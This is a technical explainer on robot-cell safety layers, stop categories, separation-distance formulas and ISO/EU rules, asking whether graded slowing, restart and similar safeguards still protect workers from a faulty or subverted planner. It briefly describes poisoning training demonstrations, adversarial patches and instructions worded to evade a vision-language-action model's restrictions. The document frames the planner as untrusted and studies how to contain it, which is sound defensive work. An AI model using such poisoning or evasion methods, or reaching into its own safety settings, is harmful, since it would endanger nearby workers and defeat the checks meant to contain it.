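# Do throughput-friendly robot safeguards weaken protection against a misbehaving planner?

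## Robot planners, safety layers and protective stops

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that does automated work in places closed to the public, such as factories, warehouses and laboratories. For example, one might move machined parts from a conveyor to a pallet, with no fence around it. A laser scanner at ankle height measures the distance to anything standing near the arm. When a worker walks up to look at a part, the scanner detects the worker's legs inside its field and signals a safety controller, which stops the arm before the worker can reach it.

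The planner in this cell is the software that decides which part the robot picks next, what path it takes and how fast it moves. It may be a fixed program written by an engineer, or a neural network that turns camera images and a typed instruction into motion. The safety layer consists of the sensors, logic and drive functions that can limit or stop the robot regardless of what the planner commands. In this cell, those are the scanner, the safety controller and the circuits that control power to the motors. A planner may also use its own cameras to steer around people, but that function is not part of the safety layer.

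The halt is a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers automatically to protect a person. An emergency stop requires somebody to press a red button. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a large maker of light robot arms, reserves that button for emergencies rather than routine use. *Robot stopping functions*, a safety manual from the robot maker ABB, rules out the emergency stop as a substitute for safeguarding. An emergency stop is not enough because it helps only if someone notices the danger in time and can reach the button.

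Safety layers usually do more than stop the arm when a scanner trips. Universal Robots' safety layers also limit joint speed, tool speed, force and momentum, and set planes in space that the arm may not cross. If the arm exceeds a limit, it stops, whatever instruction it was following. Two independent channels check each other so that a single fault cannot disable the function. These protections depend on the planner being unable to edit the limits. The International Organization for Standardization's technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) therefore requires a password or similar measure to protect the safety settings, and an identifier such as a checksum to reveal any change to them.

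### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping by what happens to drive power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* also describes what happens to the arm's path.

In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered while they slow the arm along the path, then lose power as soon as it stops. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* specifies that a category 2 stop also follows the path, but the power stays on afterwards and the safety system monitors that the arm remains where it stopped.

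The term "protective stop" does not specify which of these stops occurs. On a Universal Robots arm, a scanner or light curtain triggers a category 2 stop, while a violated limit or an internal fault triggers a category 1 or 0 stop. *Robot stopping functions* reports that ABB users can choose between categories 0 and 1 for the same scanner signal.

Production engineers have reasons to prefer the gentler stops. According to an older ABB manual, *Safety System*, a category 0 stop may require special restart routines if the arm has strayed from its path, whereas an arm that stopped on its path restarts more easily. Robots resume fastest after a category 2 stop. This type of stop also spares the contactors, the heavy switches that connect the drives to their power supply, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of OSHA, the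 US workplace safety agency.

A category 2 stop does not physically disconnect the motors from power, so they could still move the stopped arm, and the worker's protection depends on the monitoring. According to OSHA, any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop, similar to an emergency stop. At worst, a stray command from the planner could therefore move the arm until that second stop takes effect. If the monitoring is fast, this movement is small but not zero.

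### Keeping a distance, or limiting the contact

The scanner in the example cell performs speed and separation monitoring, which means keeping the person and robot far enough apart that the robot can stop before contact. The protective separation distance is the smallest distance at which the robot can begin to stop and still halt before the person reaches it. ISO's 2016 specification allowed this distance to be fixed or variable. A variable distance can shrink when the robot moves slowly, because a slow arm needs less room to stop. The standards give a formula for the variable distance.

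Power and force limiting, by contrast, allows the robot to touch a person, provided that the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays below injury or pain limits. OSHA describes two ways to achieve this. The robot can be built too light or too slow to do harm, or it can use sensors, such as torque sensors in every joint, to trigger safety logic that slows or stops the arm. Robots of the second kind usually run well below their maximum speeds and loads, because an arm that hits someone with too much energy can do harm even if it stops quickly after contact.

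The limits depend on whether the contact is transient, meaning the arm strikes a body part that is free to recoil, or quasi-static, meaning it clamps the body part against something such as a fixture or table. They also vary by body region, and the guidance that OSHA cites excludes contact with the face, temples and throat.

The safety of a contact also depends on the tool and workpiece. An integrator (the firm that assembles the robot, tooling and safeguards into a working cell) measures contact force and pressure with a particular gripper and part. If the planner can make the robot pick up something else, such as a part with a sharp edge, the same force acts on a smaller area and the pressure is higher than the integrator measured. The arm may then cut someone even though it stays within every force limit.

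Many cells combine the two methods. The robot runs fast while nobody is near. As a person approaches, it slows to a speed at which contact would be tolerable.

### What changed in 2025

For years, manufacturers sold "collaborative robots", or cobots, a name that suggested the arm was safe by itself. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the revised Part 2 of ISO 10218, covers complete robot cells and does not use the terms "collaborative robot" or "collaborative operation". Only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the tool, the workpieces, the surrounding machinery and the task program. Part 1 covers the robot alone, and its final draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), refers only to the robot's "capabilities for collaborative applications".

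John Jakomin, chief engineer of the robotics company Slip Robotics, called the change an "overdue correction" in Manufacturing Dive, arguing that collaboration describes how people use a robot. His reasoning fits the earlier example of the sharp-edged part, since the same arm can be harmless in one cell and dangerous in the next.

Most of the 2016 specification moved into the new edition, with some renaming. The older document listed four collaborative methods: safety-rated monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The new edition lists only the last three under collaborative applications. It renames the monitored stop "monitored standstill" and places it among the general safety functions, although trade articles still often list all four methods. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025)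 describes the broader aim as making explicit the functional safety requirements that the old text had implied. By Universal Robots' count, Part 1 went from four named safety functions to 15.

Both vocabularies will stay in use for some time. In May 2026 Universal Robots still certified its arms to the 2011 edition and planned to certify new products to the 2025 edition by January 2027. Robots already in service keep their original certification.

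Including the task program makes learned planners harder to assess. An integrator can run a fixed program and inspect every move it will make, but can't do this for a neural network that composes new motions from each camera image. The case for safety therefore has to rely much more on the safety layer.

### Why plants want fewer stops

If a robot stops whenever someone walks past, a busy cell loses production throughout the day. Running the robot slowly all the time also reduces output. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that integrators typically set one constant speed to suit the most restrictive collision possible at the workplace, which lengthens every cycle, including those with nobody nearby. According to *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, most improvements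 in operator safety have reduced efficiency, and inefficient systems are less accepted. Efficiency matters for safety as well as for commercial reasons, because people sometimes bypass safeguards that get in their way.

Designers have therefore softened the plain stop in several ways.

- **Graded slowing** reduces the robot's speed, in steps or continuously, as a person approaches, instead of stopping it at once.
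- **Automatic restart** resumes motion when the safeguard reads clear, without anyone pressing a reset button.
- **Muting** suspends a safeguard automatically and temporarily during a defined part of normal operation, for instance while a loaded pallet passes through a light curtain.
- **Motion prediction** estimates where the person, the robot or both will be a moment later, so that the robot can keep moving when the estimate shows no conflict.

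### Three kinds of misbehaving planner

A misbehaving planner is one whose commands may be arbitrary. Planners can come to misbehave in different ways, some of them new with learned planners. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the risks of vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Companies are already deploying such models in industrial manufacturing.

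The most ordinary case is a faulty planner, which fails on inputs its makers expected. For example, a programmer might swap two coordinates, or a network might misjudge a grasp and base its next ten moves on the mistake. Li and colleagues note that a single perception failure can cascade through a long sequence of actions. Some of these models also produce actions in chunks, choosing a series of moves from one observation. This makes the motion smoother, but the arm may still be carrying out moves that the planner chose before the worker came into view.

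A planner can also fail on unfamiliar input even if it has no bugs. Most vision-language-action models learn by imitation. Training adjusts the network to make the actions in a set of human demonstrations probable, given the accompanying images and instructions. The training objective doesn't cover scenes missing from the demonstrations. The network still outputs an action when there is a new fixture, odd lighting or a worker crouching in an unfamiliar spot, but nobody has checked what that action will be.

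A subverted planner is one whose commands are influenced by an attacker. The attacker can add altered demonstrations to the training data, so that a particular object in the camera's view later triggers an action the attacker chose. Other attacks need no access to training. Li and colleagues describe printed patches that mislead the vision system and instructions worded to get past a model's restrictions.

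Anyone repairing the planner has to know whether a mistake or an attacker caused the misbehavior, since more training data won't get rid of an attacker. The distinction doesn't matter for the safety layer, whose inputs are quantities such as the arm's position, its speed and the distance to the nearest person's legs. A fast swing toward the worker produces the same measurements, and does the same damage, whether a typing error or a saboteur caused it.

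The cases differ in likelihood, and conventional practice relies on that difference. A risk assessment considers both how severe a harm would be and how probable it is, and ISO limits the 2025 standard to hazards from intended use and from misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. Assigning a probability makes sense for failures of a worn sensor or a well-tested program. It's hard to see how anyone would estimate one for a network that meets a scene unlike anything in its training. An attacker can also wait for the exact moment that a random error would almost never hit.

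A worst-case analysis does not need that number. It assumes that the planner issues the most harmful command available at the worst possible time, and checks whether the safety layer still keeps the person within the stated limit. If the safety layer does so for every possible command, the limit is a planner-independent bound, which holds regardless of why the planner misbehaves.

This may be too strict for a plant that runs one fixed program, tested over years. Such a plant may sensibly accept a safeguard that would fail only against deliberate timing, because somebody can vouch for the planner. The case for accepting it weakens as planners become harder to inspect.

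Besides sending arbitrary commands, an attacker might blind the scanner or rewrite the safety settings. Either would break the safety layer itself, so any bounds that assume working sensors and correct settings would no longer hold. The 2025 edition of Part 1 addresses this threat separately. According to Universal Robots, it requires a security assessment of the robot and, where a cyber threat could create a safety risk, measures against unauthorised access to hardware, software and configuration data.

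A plain protective stop passes the worst-case test if its sensors and settings are intact. Once the scanner trips, the arm must stop, and the planner cannot restart it while the worker remains in the field. Each softened version lets the arm move in some situation where the plain stop would have held it still, and relies on a further assumption to justify this: that the robot actually slows down, that a clear sensor reading means the cell is empty, that the object crossing the light curtain is a pallet, or that the arm will go where predicted. A misbehaving planner may be able to make some of these assumptions false, so the question is which softened safeguards still protect the worker whatever the planner commands.

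## What a planner-independent worst case is

A planner-independent bound is a conditional statement about what can happen in a robot cell: for every sequence of commands the planner could issue, if the assumptions A hold, then the outcome P holds. The assumptions cover the hardware, the sensing and the people. P describes what the safety engineer wants to guarantee, for example that the moving arm never touches the worker. Write u for the planner's command sequence and w for everything else that varies in the cell, such as how the worker walks, how hard the brakes grip and how far off the scanner reads. The bound is then

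$$\text{for all } u \text{ and all } w:\quad A(w) \Rightarrow P(u,w)$$

A depends on w and not on u, and most of the difficulty is in keeping it that way. Suppose an engineer writes "the arm moves at 0.5 m/s or less" into A, but only the planner keeps the arm that slow. A then covers only planners that respect the limit, so it doesn't help against one that exceeds it. If a drive function holds the arm below 0.5 m/s whatever the planner commands, the engineer can instead assume that the drive function works, which is a testable assumption about hardware.

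### What the bound leaves open

A proven bound rules out only the harm named in P, and only while everything in A is true, so people can still get hurt if an assumption fails. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, and the bound doesn't cover somebody who runs at the arm. Nor does it cover a worker hidden from the scanner behind a pallet, because the assumption about sensing is then false.

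A low accident rate does not establish a worst-case bound, because it averages over the commands a planner tends to issue and the moments when people tend to be nearby. A planner that makes one wild swing in ten million picks could have an excellent safety record in a cell with no such bound. A cell with a sound bound can also have a poor record if its workers often run or its scanner window is often dirty.

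In A, probability can still describe the hardware. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The 2025 edition sets reliability grades for safety functions according to the robot's mass, force and speed. Class I robots have an arm of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s, and they need only performance level b or safety integrity level 1. Robots that exceed any of these limits need the stricter performance level d or safety integrity level 2. These grades suit a part such as a relay, whose maker can estimate how often it fails. An engineer can therefore claim that the safety hardware very probably works and that, while it works, no command can cause the harm in P.

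The choice of P also matters. Speed and separation monitoring aims to bound contact, whereas power and force limiting aims to bound injury. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that, to stay within the injury limits, the robot must keep below a speed that depends on its mass and shape and on tabulated force and pressure values. A bound on injury is harder to make planner-independent because the planner may choose what the gripper holds, including a part with a sharp edge.

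Even a guarantee that the moving arm never touches the worker doesn't cover injuries from thrown or dropped parts. ISO's 2016 specification lists loss of the workpiece and ejected parts among the hazards that an integrator must consider. A planner that opened the gripper in mid-swing could hit a worker standing well outside the separation distance with a thrown part, without violating the guarantee.

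### Deriving the protective separation distance

Imagine that the worker has just come close enough to trigger the safeguard and keeps walking straight at the arm. For a reaction time T_r, the safety layer is still processing the signal and the arm has not begun to brake. Braking then takes a further time T_s. The worker and the arm close the gap from both sides until the arm halts, so the safeguard must trigger while the gap is at least

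$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- **S_h** is the distance the worker walks during both phases, v_h × (T_r + T_s). The walking speed v_h is 1.6 m/s unless the system monitors the person's actual speed.
- **S_r** is the distance the arm travels before braking starts. At a constant speed v_r, this is v_r × T_r.
- **S_s** is the distance the arm travels while braking. At a constant deceleration a, this is v_r² / 2a.
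- **C** is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. It depends on the sensor's type, resolution and mounting.
- **Z_d and Z_r** are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

An example cell has a reaction time of 0.2 s, an arm that brakes at 5 m/s², and a single margin of 0.2 m that covers C and both measurement errors. These are round numbers, not measurements from a real robot. When the arm moves at 1.5 m/s, it takes 0.3 s to brake. The worker covers 0.8 m in the 0.5 s before the arm halts, and the arm covers 0.3 m before braking and 0.225 m during it. Adding the margin gives 1.525 m. At 0.5 m/s, braking takes 0.1 s and the total falls to 0.805 m.

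The worker's walking accounts for more than half the distance in both cases, so the distance grows quickly with reaction time. At 1.5 m/s, each additional 0.1 s adds 0.31 m.

That makes the source of the reaction time important. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) works through an example for Universal Robots' UR10e arm, with a speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. The result is 0.236 m, before adding the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. The 4 ms is only two cycles of the robot's control loop, and a complete safety layer also needs time to detect the person and pass on the signal. If that brought the reaction time to 100 ms, the distance would rise to about 0.87 m.

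The example's 50 mm stopping distance is also implausible for an arm moving at 5 m/s, which would have to brake at 250 m/s² or more, about 25 times the acceleration of gravity. The figure is believable only if a safety function keeps the arm slow enough to stop within 50 mm, which means keeping it far below 5 m/s. If no such function is active, the formula gives a distance that is too short.

Stopping times also vary from one run to the next. COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test protocol for robot arms, includes a worked example in which the sensor sits at 1.85 m on the measuring line. In one run the arm takes 0.49 s to react and stop, so the sensor must trigger at 1.844 m or farther out, and the cell passes. In another run the arm takes 0.53 s, so the sensor would have to trigger at 1.898 m or farther out, and the cell fails. The protocol recommends ten repeats of each test. A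 worst-case argument has to use the slowest stop the hardware can produce rather than the average.

### Which robot speed to use

The safety layer could take the robot's speed from four sources: the rated maximum, the commanded speed, the speed the robot reports, and the speed an external sensor measures. A misbehaving planner could falsify some of these much more than others.

The rated maximum comes from the data sheet, and no command changes it. Using it is also the most restrictive choice, because the cell then needs the full separation distance even when the arm is barely moving.

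The commanded speed comes from the planner, so the safety layer can't rely on it when the planner may be misbehaving. A subverted planner could report 0.5 m/s to the safety layer and send 1.5 m/s to the motors. A planner that hasn't been subverted could also predict the arm's motion incorrectly.

A self-reported speed usually comes from sensors in the joints. The planner can't alter the reading if it travels to the safety controller over a protected channel, but a subverted planner can rewrite it if it passes through the computer that runs the planner. The reading may also be old. If it reaches the safety controller 0.2 s late, an arm accelerating at 5 m/s² has gained 1 m/s in that time, so a reading of 0.5 m/s that was accurate when taken could describe an arm that is now moving at 1.5 m/s.

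Readings from an external sensor that tracks the arm are harder to falsify, since the planner has no access to the sensor's data. But the planner controls the arm and might move it behind a fixture that blocks the sensor's view, so the safety layer has to stop the arm when a measurement is missing.

Researchers can make a worst case depend on the planner without noticing, even when they use a fixed separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated its fixed distance from the highest speed measured while the arm moved without constraints. That speed depends on the motions the arm happened to make, and another planner might drive the same arm faster. The calculation also used half the top speed, to represent an arm that is slowing down. Half is the correct average for uniform braking, but it is too low for the reaction time, when the arm has not started to slow.

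COVR is stricter on this point. It requires the tester to run the arm at its maximum velocity unless a safety function monitors the robot's speed, because without monitoring nothing guarantees that the arm will keep to its programmed speed.

The same protocol shows why conventional testing is hard to apply to learned planners. Testers trigger stops at many points along the programmed path because they can't tell in advance which point is the worst. Any later change to the program requires a new validation, so a planner that composes its own motions would need one with every pick. For cells whose safety zone never changes, the protocol allows a simpler test at the highest expected payload and velocity. For an arbitrary planner, these have to be the highest that the hardware permits.

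### Why an accurate current speed is not enough

Suppose the safety layer has a perfect sensor, which measures the arm's speed as 0.5 m/s. The safety layer calculates a separation distance of 0.805 m and lets the worker come that close before it triggers a stop. At that moment, the planner commands full acceleration. The arm speeds up at 5 m/s² throughout the 0.2 s reaction time and is moving at 1.5 m/s when the brakes engage.

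| Contribution to the distance (m) | Steady 1.5 m/s | Steady 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s, then accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's walk | 0.800 | 0.480 | 0.800 |
| Arm during reaction time | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Arm during braking | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Margin | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| **Separation distance needed** | **1.525** | **0.805** | **1.425** |

The cell needed 1.425 m of separation and had 0.805 m. Even if every position measurement were exact and the whole margin were free space, the worker and the arm would collide 0.1 s after braking began, with the arm still moving at 1 m/s. That is twice the speed the safety layer measured when it calculated that the worker was far enough away.

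Every sensor reading in this case was correct, including the arm's speed when the safety layer read it. But the formula needs the arm's speed over the next fraction of a second, which the planner controls.

One fix is to calculate the distance using the highest speed the arm could reach before braking starts. This restores the bound but removes most of the benefit of slowing down. Dropping from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s appeared to shorten the distance by 0.72 m, but if the arm can speed up again, to a limit of 1.5 m/s, the reduction is only 0.1 m. The alternative is for the safety layer to enforce the lower speed so that the planner can't raise it.

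The standards define S_r as the distance the arm actually contributes during the reaction time. They do not justify calculating it as current speed multiplied by reaction time unless something prevents the arm from accelerating. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) identifies constant speed during the reaction time as an assumption behind the simplified formula, along with constant acceleration while stopping and a person whose movements change more slowly than the robot's.

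Both generations of the standard also call for speed functions within the safety layer. Omron's *Collaborative Robots Speed and Separation*, a guide to the 2016 specification, lists a safety-rated monitored speed function and a safety-rated monitored stop among the robot's requirements. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition moves the distance formulas into Annex L, which is normative, so anyone claiming conformity must follow it. The new edition also defines speed-limit monitoring as a separate safety function and ties separation monitoring more explicitly to the reliability requirements for safety functions.

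Monitoring solves the problem only if it stops the arm when the arm exceeds a set limit. This constrains what the planner can do next, although the arm will overshoot the limit a little before the stop takes effect. A function that only measures the current speed gives the safety layer a trustworthy number, but that number may be out of date a moment later. Guidance on measurement is still incomplete. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *RIA TR R15.1006-202X* lists a US technical report as under development. The report is meant to cover how, and under what conditions, to measure the speeds and positions of robots, workpieces and obstacles.

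### A test for added assumptions

Every softened safeguard adds an assumption to A. To decide whether the bound is still planner-independent, it helps to ask whether the planner can affect whether that assumption holds and, if so, whether the safety layer detects a breach early enough for the robot to stop before the harm in P occurs.

If the planner cannot affect whether an assumption holds, adding that assumption does not weaken protection against the planner. If it can, the safety layer has to detect a violation in time to respond. Otherwise, the bound is guaranteed only for well-behaved planners.

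The formula already covers a worker who walks straight at the arm at the worst moment, at the assumed speed of 1.6 m/s, so a planner gains nothing by luring somebody in. It could do so by dropping a part, since COVR describes a typical misuse in which an operator reaches into the robot's workspace on impulse to pick up a part that slipped out of the gripper. To gain anything, the planner would have to make the person move faster than 1.6 m/s, perhaps by startling them, and the engineer should consider whether the cell makes that plausible.

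The planner may be able to lengthen the reaction time. If it shares a network with the safety layer, it could flood the network with traffic and delay the stop signal. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires countermeasures against delayed, corrupted or masked messages in safety communication. For example, a receiver can stop the arm if a message that is due at regular intervals fails to arrive. The planner can still cause a delay, but the safety layer detects it, and the arm has room to stop as long as the engineer includes the longest tolerated gap between messages in the reaction time.

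Braking is more troublesome because the planner decides what to lift and how far to reach, and a heavier load or a more extended arm takes longer to stop. For robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance, the 2025 edition requires manufacturers to supply stopping data at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, payload and extension. Using the 100 per cent figures covers every command within the robot's ratings, but an integrator who uses the figures for the robot's usual load assumes that the planner will never pick up anything heavier. Without a safety-rated measurement of the load, a heavier one may go unnoticed until the arm fails to slow as expected, which is too late. Wear can also weaken the brakes, and a planner that causes frequent stops may speed it up.

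The assumption that the arm will keep its current speed fails in a different way. The planner can influence the speed, and a good sensor will detect the acceleration. But if the safety layer needs 0.2 s to respond, the arm in the illustrative cell reaches 1.5 m/s before braking begins, and the worker still comes too close.

A planner-independent worst case does not require a fixed separation distance. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes formal versions of separation monitoring that overestimate the reachable sets of the robot and the people around it, which are all the positions they could occupy within a given time. These let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as the system can measure the person's pose continuously.

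### Keeping the planner out of the safety settings

The argument fails if the planner can reconfigure the safety layer. A planner with write access to the speed limit could raise it from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, and one with write access to the scanner's configuration could shrink the protected field. The planner's commands would then pass every check because it had changed what the checks permit.

COVR warns that the safety configuration is often part of the robot program, or inseparable from it. It recommends keeping a backup of the tested program and locking the controller so that only authorised people can modify the program or the safety settings. That lock suits a cell whose program never changes, but a learned planner, or one that writes new robot programs from typed instructions, needs permission to change the robot's motions all day. The integrator therefore has to separate permission to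 move the arm from permission to edit the safety limits.

The passwords and checksums that ISO required in 2016 help with this, and the 2025 edition has a dedicated clause on protecting safety parameters. A checksum reveals a change but doesn't prevent it. To preserve the bound, the safety layer has to compare the checksum with an approved value that the planner can't supply, and stop the arm from moving if they differ.

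European law will soon cover part of this precondition. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, applies from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment, and the machine must not make hazardous changes to those functions' settings or rules. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

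Other parts of the regulation come close to requiring a planner-independent bound. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a planner's mistakes could reasonably count as such errors. The control system must also withstand attacks, but only "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts", and only where appropriate to the risks. The regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury, so a manufacturer may treat a very unlikely command differently from a likely one.

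For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise from the intended evolution of that behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. A manufacturer with a learned planner would struggle to list those hazards. A planner-independent bound lets it argue, without predicting how the planner will change, that the arm still can't reach anyone.

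The regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components and embedded systems that use self-evolving machine learning to ensure safety functions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. A learned planner does not fall into that category as long as a separate, conventional safety layer protects people. If the manufacturer relies on the planner's own cameras to avoid workers, the planner is performing a safety function and may need the assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety layer. However, the regulation contains no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out. It is therefore unclear whether a network that its maker trains once and then freezes would qualify.

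The rules for learned safety functions are also changing. Until May 2026, the EU's AI Act was due to apply its high-risk requirements directly to AI safety components in machinery. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then exempted those components and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that nobody yet knows how completely the safeguards will carry over. They describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The learned system there is the safety layer, so a bound that assumes working sensors would not cover its failure.

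## Graded slowing and whether the robot obeys

Graded slowing adds the assumption that the arm will slow down when somebody approaches. The ordinary robot controller, which also carries out the planner's commands, can lower the speed on request. Alternatively, the safety layer can set a speed limit and stop the arm if it moves faster. The two methods look the same on the shop floor unless the planner misbehaves. If it does, the size of the protective field (the zone in which a person triggers a stop) depends on which method the cell uses.

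### The ramp from full speed to standstill

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe an arrangement already running in two production cells. A laser scanner watches a protective field close to the robot and a warning field around it. If d is the distance from the worker to the robot, d₀ the boundary of the protective field and d₁ the boundary of the warning field, the controller multiplies the arm's nominal speed by

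$$s(d)=\begin{cases}0 & d\le d_0\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-d_0}{d_1-d_0} & d_0<d<d_1\\[2pt] 1 & d\ge d_1\end{cases}$$

The arm runs at full speed outside the warning field and stops inside the protective field. Between the two boundaries its speed falls linearly, so it runs at half speed midway. Other curves would work, but a safety assessor can easily follow a straight line during acceptance testing.

If the arm could be trusted to follow the ramp, the protective field could be very small. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the separation formula around to get the highest safe speed at a given distance. For the illustrative cell, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, this works out as

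$$v_{\max}(d)=\sqrt{1.56+10d}-2.6$$

The result is 1.5 m/s at 1.525 m and zero at 0.52 m. A straight ramp between those distances stays below the curve, so an engineer might conclude that a 0.52 m protective field is enough.

| Distance to worker (m) | Speed on the ramp (m/s) | Highest safe speed (m/s) | Missing distance if the arm stays at 1.5 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.525 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
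| 1.250 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 0.275 |
| 1.000 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| 0.805 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.720 |
| 0.520 | 0 | 0 | 1.005 |

The same thing happens with a single reduced speed. A protective field sized for 0.5 m/s is 0.72 m too short if the arm keeps moving at 1.5 m/s.

Bajrami and colleagues avoid this by sizing the field for the arm's top speed rather than its speed on the ramp. In their method, a smaller field requires a lower top speed unless the robot can brake harder. They proposed shrinking one cell's field from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. In the illustrative cell, that change would lower the permissible top speed from about 1.76 to 1.39 m/s. Productivity in their two cells still rose by 9% on average, which makes sense if passers-by had been triggering the larger fields.

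In a cell sized this way, the ramp is an extra precaution. The bound holds without it as long as something other than the planner keeps the arm from exceeding its top speed.

### Requested and enforced slowing

*SAFETY MONITORING FUNCTIONS*, a chapter from a Mitsubishi robot manual, describes both mechanisms in one machine. The controller first multiplies the speed in the program by a percentage, called an override. With a 50% override, a program that normally moves the arm at 1 m/s moves it at 0.5 m/s, but a planner that commands 1.5 m/s gets 0.75 m/s. Separate monitoring provides the cap that the override lacks, by stopping the robot if the scaled speed is still above a set limit.

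Drive engineers call the enforced version safely limited speed. Pilz's *Safely reduced speed (SLS)* says the drive must shut down safely when the monitoring detects a violation, ideally by braking in a controlled way before power is removed. Some drives can also slow the motor themselves. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Functional description*, one setting makes the safety function limit the inverter, the electronics that feed the motor. With that setting off, the function does not act on the inverter.

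ABB's *Collaborative Speed Control add-in* (2026) is the manual for a product that tells a robot arm to slow down or stop when someone approaches, then checks that it has. When a scanner detects somebody in the warning area, a program written in RAPID, ABB's ordinary robot language, slows the arm to 250 mm/s. If the person reaches the protecting area, the same program brings the arm to a standstill. SafeMove, ABB's safety controller, allows the program time to act, then stops the arm if it is still too fast 550 ms after the warning signal or still moving 650 ms after the protecting signal.

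Anyone who can edit the RAPID program can turn the slowdown off by changing one value from TRUE to FALSE, or replace the 250 mm/s with another number. A planner that writes its own robot programs might be able to do either. SafeMove stores its limits separately, so the arm would run at full speed for 550 ms and then stop.

The 650 ms delay is easier to overlook, but with it even the stop begins as a request. Suppose the arm in the illustrative cell is already down to 0.25 m/s when the worker enters the protecting area. With no delay, a field sized for that speed would extend 0.66 m. During the 650 ms, the worker and arm can close another 1.2 m, so the field must extend about 1.86 m to cover a misbehaving planner. ABB lets the integrator change both delays based on a risk assessment and requires validation after any change to the safety configuration.

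According to the manual's troubleshooting chapter, the ordinary program without SafeMove behind it can move the arm at up to 250 mm/s while a person is standing in the protecting area. This happens if nobody has loaded the safety template, or somebody has removed its standstill check, and that person restarts the program after somebody has moved the stopped arm by hand.

Protection also depends on what triggers enforcement. Henrik Berlin of ABB quoted the release notes for an older function, LimitSpeed, in SjoLi's forum thread *limiting the robot speed*. LimitSpeed slows the arm but is not safety-rated by itself. Once the arm has slowed, LimitSpeed sets an output that SafeMove can use to activate a tighter limit. If nothing else in the cell activates that limit, it never applies to an arm that fails to slow. The newer add-in starts its timer from the scanner signal, so a planner can't avoid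 the check by ignoring the request to slow down.

Some research controllers build the slowing into the arm's motion. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses virtual springs and dampers to push the arm away from a person's hand, with more force when the hand approaches fast. To guide the tuning of the springs, the study totalled the time the arm spent closer than the protective separation distance. It assumed that people approach at 0.8 m/s, half the usual 1.6 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, the required distance would be 0.18 m longer, and the arm would probably have spent more time inside it. Better tuning can reduce that time, but it does not limit an arm whose planner overrides the springs.

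### Reduced settings on a Universal Robots arm

What users of Universal Robots arms often call "reduced mode" is a second set of values for the safety functions that limit joint position and speed, the tool's pose, speed and force, momentum, power, stopping time and stopping distance. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* states that it is not a mode and is "not a safety function". Switching to the reduced settings only changes the values, so the worker's protection comes from the safety functions that use them.

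Those functions are rated performance level d, category 3. Each has a probability of dangerous failure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or fewer than one dangerous failure in about 630 years of continuous running. The planner can't override their limits, which take precedence over any speed set in a program or script, according to a reply in *Reduced Mode with a script move command*, a thread on the company's forum.

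The limits don't make a fast program slow down gracefully, however. In another discussion thread, *Reduced mode and movement speeds*, a user had connected a light curtain to the reduced settings, hoping that the arm would continue slowly when somebody reached in, but the motion ended in a safety-limit error. *Smoother transition to reduced mode* describes a "soft" reduced mode that avoids such jolts. The sensor signal starts a thread in the robot program that turns down the speed slider, without using the safety controller's reduced settings. The motion is smoother, but the safety controller doesn't enforce the slowdown, so a planner that can end the thread or turn the slider back up can cancel it.

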